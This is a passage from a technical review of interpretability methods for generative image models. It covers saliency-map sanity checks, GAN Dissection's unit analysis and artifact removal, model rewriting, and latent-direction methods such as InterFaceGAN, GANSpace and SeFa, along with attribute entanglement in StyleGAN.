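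On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, xAI-GAN with LIME scored 210.0 using 20% of the data, and a standard GAN scored 214.8 using all of it. This is weak evidence that xAI-GAN needs less data, because scores above 200 mean that both models produced very poor images, and there was no standard GAN trained on 20% of the data for comparison.

Backpropagation already turns the single number a standard GAN uses into a separate gradient for each pixel, though Nagisetty and colleagues describe their feedback as richer than that number. In the saliency version of their method, M is essentially the size of the same gradient, so this version mostly enlarges gradients that were already large. LIME and DeepSHAP add something new, but a better FID doesn't show that their explanations are correct. Testing that would require a control, such as random masks.

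In the University of Waterloo thesis *Towards Explainable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yu (2022) concludes that explanation tools provide some insight into the discriminator but that their explanations "are not enough". Yu then analysed the discriminator to find out why a GAN leaves out whole classes of objects, and gave each object a "Discriminative Score", which correlated with how the objects were distributed. To control the images in an interpretable way, Yu used the embedding space of a conditional GAN, which receives a label as well as random numbers.

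GAN theory suggests why heat maps of the discriminator can't be enough to explain how the generator makes images. If the generator is perfect, the best discriminator returns 0.5 for every image. Its gradient is then zero everywhere and the heat map is blank, although the generator still produces complete images. Finding out how it produces them requires intervening on the generator's units or latent code.

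### Sanity checks

A heat map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and the second retrains the network on shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned from the data.

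Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on image classifiers. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each step back through the network, failed. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training.

A saliency method may fail a sanity check partly because of the choice of test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation also passed, and the maps highlighted the correct object.

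Grad-CAM's success is encouraging for the VAE maps, which use the same calculation, but that success was with class scores, not latent coordinates. Liu and colleagues did not report either test for their VAE maps. The first would be easy to run by randomising the encoder's weights. The second needs labels, which an ordinary VAE doesn't use, though one could retrain an Attri-VAE after shuffling the patients' ages.

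Another useful check would be how much the map depends on the chosen coordinate. The plain activation maps of Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues don't use any coordinate, yet they almost match the gradient-weighted ones. Those gradient-weighted maps combine all the coordinates, so maps for single coordinates may match less closely.

Other tests check whether the highlighted pixels matter to the encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a plain autoencoder trained to remove noise from images of digits. They covered the pixels that each of several methods rated most important and measured how far the whole latent code moved, rather than a single coordinate. It moved much further than when they covered random pixels.

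Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, tested a VAE by pasting a blue or a black square into photographs of faces. For each colour, they subtracted the average latent code of faces without the square from the average code of faces with it to get a direction in the latent space. For both colours, the position of an image's code along this direction clearly separated faces with a square from faces without one. The heat map highlighted the blue square but only parts of the black square's edges. Brocki and Chung attribute this to the gradient calculation, which fails in very dark regions. Sunglasses or a dark lesion could therefore be missing from such a map even if the latent code encodes them.

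## GANs trained on scenes: units that draw objects, and objects never drawn

Heat maps of the discriminator reveal little about the generator. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues examined the generator itself. They used Progressive GANs, whose training starts with tiny images and moves on to larger ones. Each model was trained on one kind of scene from LSUN, a large collection of photographs, such as kitchens, bedrooms or the outsides of churches. Scenes suit this work because they contain objects that people can name and a program can locate pixel by pixel.

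Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give a later account of the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. The generator passes a latent code of 512 numbers through 15 convolutional layers to make an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Many of the experiments concern layer 4, which has 512 units. Each unit's map is 8 by 8, so one value corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the image.

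### Matching units to objects

The first step is to find units whose activity coincides with an object. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image with an object class, marks the trees in a generated image. Bau and colleagues then enlarge a unit's map to the size of the image, keep the places where the activation exceeds a threshold, and score the overlap by the intersection over union (IoU):

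IoU = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

Suppose a unit is active over 9,000 pixels, the segmentation network marks 7,000 pixels as tree, and 4,000 pixels are in both areas. The union is 9,000 + 7,000 − 4,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.33. In practice, the counts come from a sample of about a thousand images.

A unit unrelated to trees would also overlap them a little. If its 9,000 pixels were placed at random in the image, about 960 of them would fall on trees, for an IoU of 0.06. Bau and colleagues count a unit as matched to an object if its IoU is above 0.05 and it classifies more than 75% of pixels correctly. The unrelated unit would meet both criteria, so a barely passing score for a large object is weak evidence that the unit is related to it.

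The threshold also affects the score. *GAN Dissection* chooses the threshold that makes the unit's on-off pattern most informative about the object. The 2020 paper keeps the top 1% of each unit's activations. An object that covers 10% of all pixels can then score at most 0.1, so IoUs from the two papers aren't comparable.

The best matches are far above chance. One unit in a living-room model matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29, and 65 of the layer's 512 units matched sofas well enough to count as sofa units. The dining-room unit mentioned earlier, with an IoU of 0.34, matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes, and at different angles, so it seems to correspond to tables in general rather than to one pattern of pixels.

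Units that match objects are most common in the middle of the network. Almost none appear in the first layer, and from layer 10 onwards most matches are with materials, edges and colours. Even in the middle, most units match nothing on the list. In layer 5 of a kitchen model, Bau and colleagues found matches for 67 of the 512 units: 19 with objects, 41 with parts of objects, six with colours and one with a material.

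A unit that matches an object well also may not be the only unit that draws it. The activation of one window unit predicted whether a kitchen would have a large window with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the model often drew large windows while this unit was inactive, so other units can presumably draw them too.

### Switching units off and on

The second step is the intervention, in which Bau and colleagues force a set of units off and then on. "On" means the average activation of each unit at places where the object appears. The average causal effect (ACE) is

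ACE = E[share of object pixels, units on] − E[share of object pixels, units off]

where E averages over latent codes and positions. If trees cover 30% of the image with the units on and 5% with them off, the difference is 0.25. To make rare and common objects comparable, Bau and colleagues divide by the object's usual share. If trees normally cover 12%, the result is about 2.1.

Objects tend to depend on several units, so the aim is to find the set with the largest effect. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to test. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a strength between 0 (left alone) and 1 (fully forced). They adjusted all 512 strengths together by gradient descent to raise the ACE, with a penalty to keep the strengths small, and took the 20 units with the highest strengths. In the church model, turning off units chosen this way removed more of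 the trees than turning off the same number chosen by IoU.

IoU is still a useful guide. When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, the area covered by trees in 10,000 church images fell by 53.3%, and the buildings stayed as they were.

Walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator computes more of the building than the final image shows, but the later layers might instead fill in a wall only after the tree is gone. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking for the hidden window in the network's activations while the tree is still there.

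### Units that cause artifacts

The most practical result of *GAN Dissection* concerns artifacts, visible flaws such as stains or distorted textures. For each unit, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated it most, out of a sample of 1,000, and noted the units whose images had obvious flaws. They found 20 such units among the 512 in layer 4 in about ten minutes.

Switching off those 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. People judging pairs of images preferred the repaired version to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when the units were chosen at random.

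These FID values come from 10,000 images in which the artifact units were highly active, so the improvement in the model's ordinary output is probably smaller. The comparison with random units rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would help. A stricter comparison would use units that are equally active in the flawed images but that nobody had linked to flaws.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a record of a talk about the same work, gives different figures: 52.87 before, 32.11 after, and 52.27 with random units. The relative improvement is similar, at 39% compared with 37%.

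This procedure requires a person to look at the images, so Bau and colleagues also tried an automatic one. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the list made by hand.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that this automatic method can pick the wrong units. In a church model, the unit with the fifth-worst FID out of 512 was most active in images that looked natural. A set of images can differ statistically from the training data without being flawed, for example if it contains only one style of church.

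Their own method needs some labels. They sorted 2,000 generated images into normal and flawed, trained a classifier on them together with real photographs, and used Grad-CAM heat maps to locate the flaws. A unit's defect score is the average IoU between its active area and the heat map. Tousi and colleagues then either switched off the worst units in one layer or weakened the worst 20% in each of the early layers in turn. The table gives the FID of 1,000 flawed images from each of three Progressive GANs:

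| Treatment | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units with the highest defect score | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Highest defect scores, layer by layer | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
| *Normal images, for comparison* | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

Switching off the units with the worst FID harmed face images more than switching off random units did. The layer-by-layer method improved church images almost to the level of normal ones, but improved faces only slightly. People relabelled 500 repaired images from each model and called about half of them normal. Some repairs changed things that weren't broken, for example by removing a person's glasses or turning the face.

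The discriminator could not replace the labels, because its scores for normal and flawed images overlapped and did not reflect how severe the flaws were.

In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) study neurons (single positions in a unit's map) linked to flaws, without using labels or a second network. They noticed that these neurons are often active only in a small region of the latent space. To measure this, they start from a latent code, move one latent coordinate in both directions until the neuron's activation reaches zero, and fit a parabola to the result. They repeat this for every coordinate and average the curvature. A sharp peak means the neuron is active only near that code.

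Jeong and colleagues suggest that training shrinks these regions. If a neuron worsens the discriminator's score, each update reduces the neuron's activation, and an artifact may be the remnant of a region that hasn't fully disappeared. They call this a partial explanation.

Images with many sharply peaked units scored lower in most models on a measure of realism based on similarity to real photographs. Trying to repair these images by weakening the units with the sharpest peaks had mixed results. It raised the average score in all four StyleGAN2 models tested, but lowered it from 1.017 to 1.002 for Progressive GAN bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. Sharp peaks can therefore help identify a flawed image even when weakening those units makes the image worse.

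### Chairs that stay and doors that won't appear

Bau and colleagues could remove most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms by switching off 20 units for each type of object. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely removed them completely. But windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some other scenes, a painting or another object that looked similar replaced the window.

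Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove from a scene when nearly all training images of that scene contain it. Conference rooms have chairs almost by definition, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so the GAN may never have learned to draw a conference room without chairs or a bedroom without windows.

This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the experiment switched off no more than 20 units. If chairs depend on as many units as the 65 that matched sofas in the living-room model, most of the chair units would still have been working. Both explanations could be true, since common objects may well occupy more units. Switching off 60 or 80 chair units would help to tell the two explanations apart, although it might also damage the rest of the room.

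Whether an object could be added depended on the location. In church images, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in layer 4 to a high value at one position. On a building, this produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall, most readily where there was already a window. No door appeared when the position was in the sky or on a tree.

To find out what happened to the missing doors, Bau and colleagues measured how much the intervention changed each later layer. The change grew through the network and peaked at layer 12, but it was smaller near sky and trees than on buildings. So the later layers' response to the door units depends on the surrounding scene. The measurement doesn't identify which units or weights are responsible, and Bau and colleagues say they could not explain why a door can't go in the sky or how the later layers suppress it.

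### Only concepts on the list

The segmentation network can only detect concepts it was trained to recognize. In *GAN Dissection*, these were 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as parts.

As a check on the labels, online workers described in one or two words what each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room model responded to. Each unit received five to nine descriptions. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The segmentation method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and a second group of workers judged 149 of those labels accurate.

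People could name the other 47 units, but the method could not. One of these units was active on the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, and it went unlabeled because the dictionary had no entry for such bars.

The method was not always at fault in the five cases where workers rejected a confident label. Workers labeled one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, whereas the method labeled it "ceiling" based on pixel counts in 1,000 images. A unit's strongest activations can therefore give a misleading impression of what it usually does.

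Because the check started with units that people could name, it doesn't show how often the method confidently labels one of the 311 units on which people did not agree.

The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that its average IoU on labelled photographs was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, so a unit's low score may partly reflect the network's errors. The network makes more mistakes on distorted images, and it labelled parts of bedrooms generated by an older GAN as "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau and colleagues removed such labels by ignoring units for which the images that activated them most had an FID of 55 or more.

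*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares models with one another instead of using a dictionary of objects. It runs a GAN's images through image-recognition networks and looks for units in different models whose activation maps rise and fall together. A pair counts only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches. This typically yields about 50 shared concepts, including contours, shading and skin tone, which a list of objects would leave out.

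A person still has to look at examples to name each concept. Because the method keeps only what several networks share, it would probably miss a quirk of one generator, such as a unit that draws a particular stain. The units it leaves out may also be harder to name. In a small sample from a language model and an image-text model, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) finds that shared units respond to coherent concepts, while others in the same layers often respond to a mixture of things.

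### Finding what a GAN leaves out

Studying units shows what a generator can draw. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of segmentation network to look for objects that a generator doesn't draw. They segmented 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones, and compared the area each object class covered in the two sets.

A church model drew too few people, cars and fences. A bedroom model drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps. To summarise such differences in one number, Bau and colleagues defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD):

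FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_g Σ_t)^½)

Here μ is the list of average areas for all classes, Σ describes how the areas vary together, and g and t stand for generated and training images. For a single class, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If curtains average 8 units of area in training images and 5 in generated ones, with standard deviations of 6 and 4, the distance is (8 − 5)² + (6 − 4)² = 13.

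| Bedroom images compared with real ones | FSD |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second sample of real images | 5.57 |

The last row shows the distance that comes from sampling alone. StyleGAN is much closer to this minimum than the others, but it still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. FID can rank the same models but doesn't show which objects account for the difference.

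If a GAN drew people so badly that the segmentation network failed to recognise them, the statistics would still count people as missing. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs containing the missing objects and tried to reproduce the photographs with the generator.

With a generator of 15 layers, ordinary inversion fails even on the generator's own images, so a bad reconstruction of a photograph would be weak evidence that the generator can't produce it. Bau and colleagues therefore inverted only the later layers, which turn inner activations r into an image. The early layers turn the latent code into r. Every image that the whole generator can make is one that the later layers can make from some r, so if no r reproduces a photograph, no latent code can either.

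The search has three steps:

1. Train a small network to invert each layer, join these networks into an encoder for the whole generator, and train the encoder further.
2. Use it to estimate a latent code for the photograph, and run the early layers on that code to get a starting value for r.
3. Adjust r through small changes to the early layers' outputs until the image is as close as possible to the photograph, with a penalty on large changes.

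On images that the GAN had made itself, this method recovered both the picture and the inner activations almost perfectly. When it fails on a real photograph, the cause is therefore more likely to be the generator than the method. This is not proof, because the penalty keeps the search near activations that the early layers would normally produce, and a distant r might reproduce the photograph. But the full generator would be unlikely to reach such an r, so the restriction matters little for the question of what the GAN draws.

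The reconstructions left people out rather than distorting them. Where a photograph had a large human figure in front of a church, the reconstruction showed the church without the figure. Fences disappeared in the same way. Given a photograph of a dining room, the bedroom model turned a table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

A GAN can thus produce convincing images partly by leaving out what it draws badly. Bau and colleagues suggest that it omits objects that are too hard. Rarity can't fully explain the omissions, because the model neglects people even though they appear more often than fountains in the church photographs. Bau and colleagues leave open why training leads to this outcome.

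The statistics also inherit the fixed dictionary, since an object without a class can't be reported missing. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the dictionary with 32,000 concepts that a sparse autoencoder learned from the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition model. They gave four text-to-image models the captions of real photographs and compared how strongly each concept was present in the real and generated images:

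δ(k) = sigmoid(average strength of concept k in generated images − average in real ones)

A value of 0.5 means no difference. A concept counts as suppressed below 0.1, which requires a gap of at least 2.2, and as exaggerated above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while wood textures and palm trees were exaggerated. Few people would have put white space on a list of concepts to check. The method still can't detect the absence of anything that DINOv2 doesn't represent.

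### Rewriting one rule

The generator's failure to draw a door in the sky suggests that it contains something like rules about what goes where. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried to change such a rule in the weights, so that every later image would follow the new one. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) presents their study as a response to the failure with the door.

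They treat a convolutional layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the list of activations at one position of the layer's input, such as 512 numbers that occur wherever the model is about to draw the top of a dome. The value v is the pattern that the layer returns for it, covering a patch of 3 by 3 positions. Retrieval is a matrix multiplication:

v ≈ Wk

where W holds the layer's weights. If the keys are perpendicular and of length 1, W can store each pair exactly, as the sum of the products vkᵀ. Multiplying by one key then returns its value, because the product of that key with every other key is zero.

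Real keys overlap, so changing the value for domes may also change walls. Bau and colleagues look for new weights that return the desired value v\* for the chosen key k\* and alter the other stored values as little as possible. The solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k\*

where C records how often different keys occur and how they overlap. The direction d determines which keys the edit affects, and Λ determines what changes in the output. (The direction lies among the layer's inputs and is not a direction in the latent space.) For a purely linear layer, Λ is (v\* − W₀k\*) divided by dᵀk\*. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues keep d fixed and find Λ by gradient descent.

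A hypothetical layer whose keys have only two numbers illustrates what C does. Suppose walls have the key (2, 0) and occur 25 times in a sample, sky has the key (0, 1) and occurs once, and we want to change domes, which have the key (1, 1). An edit along the dome's own key would change walls just as much as domes. Correcting by C gives d = (0.01, 1), which changes walls 2% as much as domes, but sky 99% as much. The method protects common contexts by letting rare ones change more, although keys of 512 numbers leave much more room to avoid such conflicts.

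The user copies an object from one generated image, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places where the change should apply. One edit of StyleGAN2 took about eight seconds. Bau and colleagues replaced the domes in a church model with spires, and separately with trees, then measured 10,000 images:

| Method | Dome pixels turned into spire | Change elsewhere | Dome pixels turned into tree | Change elsewhere |
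|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Retraining one layer freely | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Retraining all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

"Change elsewhere" measures visible difference outside the domes, where lower is better. Restricting the edit to a few directions clearly kept it from spreading, but it had drawbacks. People comparing images judged the unmodified model more realistic than the one with spires 63.8% of the time. An edit to make faces smile raised the share of smiling faces only from 78.4% to 84.4%, less than most of the alternatives.

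Bau and colleagues compared rewriting the church model with switching off its units as ways to remove watermarks. The model sometimes drew text like the watermarks on stock photographs, and in 1,000 images they counted 64 in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most correlated with the text removed all the watermarks in the middle and left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left four and began to change the rest of the image. Rewriting the model along a single direction removed all the watermarks, with few other changes.

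If a weighted combination of units isolates the text better than any set of whole units does, then *GAN Dissection* is not always labeling the right part of the network when it labels single units. This might also explain why so many units have no clear name.

In a model that generates kitchens, adding a window to a wall also adds a reflection to a shiny table. Bau and colleagues made 15 pairs of scenes, with and without bright windows, and looked for an edit that would swap the bright and dim reflections. After they changed one layer along a single direction, adding windows made the reflections dimmer. They show example images but don't report how often the reversal worked.

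An edit based on one example of a spire changed domes of many shapes in thousands of images, so the contexts that a person would call "the top of a dome" must have similar keys. This is good evidence that the generator has an internal variable corresponding to a human concept. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) later applied the same kind of update to image classifiers.

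The edits are weaker evidence about where the original rule is. Bau and colleagues tried the reflection edit at every layer and kept layer 6 because the error was lowest there. Layer 6 is therefore a good place to override the link between windows and reflections, but the unmodified model might compute that link elsewhere. A more direct test would be to erase the direction in layer 6 without replacing it and see whether reflections stop following the windows.

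## StyleGAN trained on faces: directions that change age, pose or glasses

Bau and colleagues looked for interpretable units in the generator. Researchers who study face models have more often searched the latent space for directions, such as one that makes any face look older. Much of this work concerns StyleGAN, a GAN that processes its latent code in stages, so researchers can search for directions at each stage.

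### From latent code to style values

In a Progressive GAN, the latent code enters at the first layer only. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced StyleGAN, which feeds the code to every layer:

1. A mapping network of eight layers turns the latent code z, a list of 512 normally distributed numbers, into an intermediate code w of the same length.
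2. Each layer of the generator multiplies w by its own matrix and adds a constant, which gives a list of style values for that layer's channels.
3. The generator starts from the same constant input for every image, and the style values strengthen or weaken the channels as the picture takes shape.

StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) presented in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, has one style value per channel. Changing that value scales one unit over the whole image. A StyleGAN2 that generates images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has four spaces in which to look for directions:

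| Space | What it contains | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Latent codes | 512 |
| W | Intermediate codes, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | A separate intermediate code for each of 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S (StyleSpace) | The style values themselves | 9,088 |

W is better suited than Z to straight directions for attributes such as age. Codes in Z follow a normal distribution, so every combination of values near the centre has to produce a plausible face. Suppose the training photographs contain no bearded children. If age and beard each had a straight, independent direction in Z, some random codes would produce bearded children, and the discriminator would learn to reject them. The mapping network can avoid this by leaving empty the part of W where bearded children would be. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture* measured how much the picture changes along a path between two codes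 and concluded that W is perceptually more linear than Z.

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) note in *GANSpace* that the coordinates of z are no better than random directions, because a standard normal distribution is unchanged by rotation.

### InterFaceGAN: a plane between old and young

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, proposed a method called InterFaceGAN that needs a classifier for each attribute. It takes four steps:

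1. Generate 500,000 faces and score each one for age, glasses and so on, with a classifier trained on labelled photographs of celebrities.
2. For one attribute, keep the 10,000 latent codes with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
3. Fit the flat boundary that best separates the two groups, using 70% of them.
4. Take the vector n of length 1 perpendicular to this boundary as the direction, and edit a face with z′ = z + αn.

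For a random latent code, the distance to the boundary, nᵀz, follows a standard normal distribution. An edit with α = 3 therefore moves a face by three standard deviations. Shen and colleagues found that faces more than about 5 units from the boundary no longer looked like the same person. Fewer than one random code in a million is that far from the boundary.

They then checked how often the boundary agreed with the classifier on faces from a Progressive GAN:

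| Faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases held out from fitting | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| The other 480,000 | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The top row covers only faces with extreme scores, so its high numbers are not surprising. The 80.1% for glasses may be weaker than it looks, because few of the generated faces wear glasses and labelling every face "no glasses" might score higher.

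The edits are more convincing evidence because they are interventions. Moving a code along the corresponding direction turned the head, added glasses or aged the face. The pose changed smoothly even though the boundary distinguished only left from right. Shen and colleagues also found a direction that repaired artifacts, after sorting 4,000 flawed faces by hand.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, applied the method to StyleGAN and changed w in only some of the layers. Moving w along the pose direction in all 18 layers raised the classifier's pose score by 0.51, and doing so in only the first two raised it by 0.42. Glasses depended on the first four layers, while the effect on age was spread over most of the first eight. The last ten layers, which mainly affect colour and texture, had almost no effect on any of the five attributes.

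Ageing a face also changed its identity less in W than in Z. The change, measured with a face-recognition network on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 in W and 0.47 in Z.

### GANSpace and SeFa: directions without labels

InterFaceGAN can only find attributes for which somebody has a classifier. GANSpace, the method of Härkönen and colleagues, needs no labels. It draws many random latent codes, computes the intermediate code w for each, and runs PCA on the results. The principal components form the columns of a matrix V, and the user edits a face with

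w′ = w + Vx

where x is a list of slider settings that all start at zero.

In a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a varied set of portraits, the first component mostly changed apparent gender. The second changed both gender and head rotation. Härkönen and colleagues could often separate such effects by applying a component to only a few layers. The second component rotated the head with less change in gender when applied to only the first three layers. The eleventh component changed hair colour when applied to layers 7 and 8.

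The components also separate coarse from fine changes. In all the models studied, shifts in viewpoint and layout came only from the first 20 components. In a model of cats, fixing the first eight components and randomising the other 504 kept the pose roughly the same while the cat changed. Fixing eight random directions had no such effect.

PCA ranks directions by how much w varies along them, which may not match how noticeable the changes are to a person. A user has to try the components, choose which layers to change and name the resulting edit. Härkönen and colleagues found their edits by hand in this way and judged them mostly from example pictures.

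*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020) introduced SeFa, which doesn't even need sample codes. In StyleGAN, a layer computes its style values as Aw + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights. A step n changes these values by An, whatever the starting w. SeFa looks for the step of length 1 that changes them most:

maximise ‖An‖² subject to ‖n‖ = 1

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. In a toy layer with two style values, 3w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + 3w₂, the matrix AᵀA has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 16, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 4. A unit step along the first moves the style vector a distance of 4, and a unit step along the second moves it 2. A unit step along either original coordinate combines both directions and moves it about 3.2.

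*OptGAN* (2022) shows that SeFa is approximately PCA on the weights, whereas GANSpace runs PCA on the codes. It describes both methods as surprisingly effective at finding directions that people can understand. SeFa is quick to compute, but it ignores everything after the style values, so it ranks a direction highly if it changes the style a lot, even when later layers barely respond.

### Directions that a second network can tell apart

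Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, reasoned that directions are easier to interpret if their effects are easy to distinguish. They train a set of K directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. For each training example, the procedure picks a direction aₖ and a step size ε at random and generates two images, G(z) and G(z + εaₖ). The reconstructor receives the pair and estimates which direction and what step produced it. Training adjusts both the directions and the reconstructor to minimise

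(error in identifying k) + 0.25 · |ε − estimated ε|

The generator stays fixed. Without the second term, a direction could become easy to recognise by turning every image into the same picture.

Voynov and Babenko's experiment on faces used a Progressive GAN and 200 directions. They also asked eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single, easily understood property:

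| Directions | Reconstructor's accuracy | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60% | 29% |
| Latent coordinates | 82% | 22% |
| Learned | 90% | 30% |

On faces, the reconstructor could distinguish the learned directions much better than random ones, but people found them hardly more interpretable. On handwritten digits, the gain in interpretability was large, from 6% for random directions to 47% for learned ones. A network can therefore easily tell apart directions that people find hard to name, and the method's own test gives little reason to prefer it to random directions on faces.

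The results also depend on who names the directions. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) used this method on a GAN and a VAE trained on slices of chest CT scans. They found the same eight properties in both models, including width, rotation, breast size and the height of the slice in the body. One author, who had no training in reading medical images, named them all. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced reader might have found more interesting ones. An untrained person could easily have missed a direction that changed an early sign of disease.

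### When age brings glasses with it

A direction for one attribute often changes another, which is called entanglement. Suppose the age and glasses directions have a cosine of 0.5, which means an angle of 60 degrees. In two dimensions, we can write them as

age = (1, 0)
glasses = (0.5, 0.866)

Moving a face 2 units along the age direction also moves it 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit towards glasses. A face that started 0.6 units on the "no glasses" side of the boundary therefore ends up with glasses.

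Shen and colleagues' remedy is to subtract from the age direction the part that points towards glasses:

age − 0.5 · glasses = (1, 0) − (0.25, 0.433) = (0.75, −0.433)

The product of this remainder with the glasses direction is 0.375 − 0.375 = 0, so moving along the remainder doesn't change the face's position relative to the glasses boundary. It still makes the face older, but the remainder has length 0.866, so after rescaling it to length 1, a step of 2 units raises age by only 1.73. Raising age by 2 takes a step of 2.31, which moves the face further from where it started.

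The same calculation works with several attributes at once. In the Progressive GAN, the glasses direction had a cosine of 0.38 with the age direction and 0.52 with the gender direction. Removing its components along both leaves about 84% of its length. In the example pictures, the corrected direction added glasses without ageing the face or making it look more male, but in one picture the hair blended into the background, which neither correction addressed.

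### Photographs, network or classifier?

Older people wear glasses more often than younger ones, so the overlap may simply come from the training photographs. Shen and colleagues compared the cosines between directions with the correlations between the classifier's scores on generated faces:

| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
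| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

If each score rises in a straight line along its direction and z is standard normal, the correlation must equal the cosine. The two columns agree well, which supports the straight-line assumption but doesn't show whether the photographs or the network caused the overlap.

The longer study also compared generated faces with real photographs. Attribute correlations in CelebA-HQ, the celebrity portraits used to train the Progressive GAN, were very close to those in the faces it generated. Smile and gender were nearly uncorrelated in CelebA-HQ but correlated in FFHQ, which Shen and colleagues suggest may lead to a different latent representation. This is some evidence that the correlations come from the training photographs, although the FFHQ model was a StyleGAN, so the architecture changed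 along with the data. A cleaner test would retrain one architecture on photographs in which old and young people wear glasses equally often, then measure the cosine between the age and glasses directions again.

The classifier is a third possible cause. If it treats glasses as a sign of age, the "oldest" 10,000 faces will include too many with glasses, and the age direction will point partly towards glasses. The comparison with real photographs can't rule this out, because the same classifier scored those too. Shen and colleagues also found that, in the Progressive GAN, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, while ageing a face barely affected the glasses score. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first, so it can't describe this difference. One explanation is that the classifier rates the same face as older when it has glasses.

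In StyleGAN's W space, almost all the directions were perpendicular, yet moving along the age direction still added glasses. Subtracting the projection of the age direction onto the glasses direction did not help, because the projection was already close to zero. Shen and colleagues describe this as a single age direction that includes glasses, and they suggest that flat boundaries may not fit W very well. A cosine of zero between two directions in W is therefore poor evidence that their attributes are independent in the images.

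Some combinations of attributes seem impossible to produce with a simple edit. Härkönen and colleagues found that a wrinkle direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face, and that lipstick directions hardly changed male faces. Combining their "masculine" and "child" edits also failed. They think properties like these come from the training set. The result resembles the church model's failure to add a door in the sky, since in both cases the effect of an edit depends on what is already in the picture.

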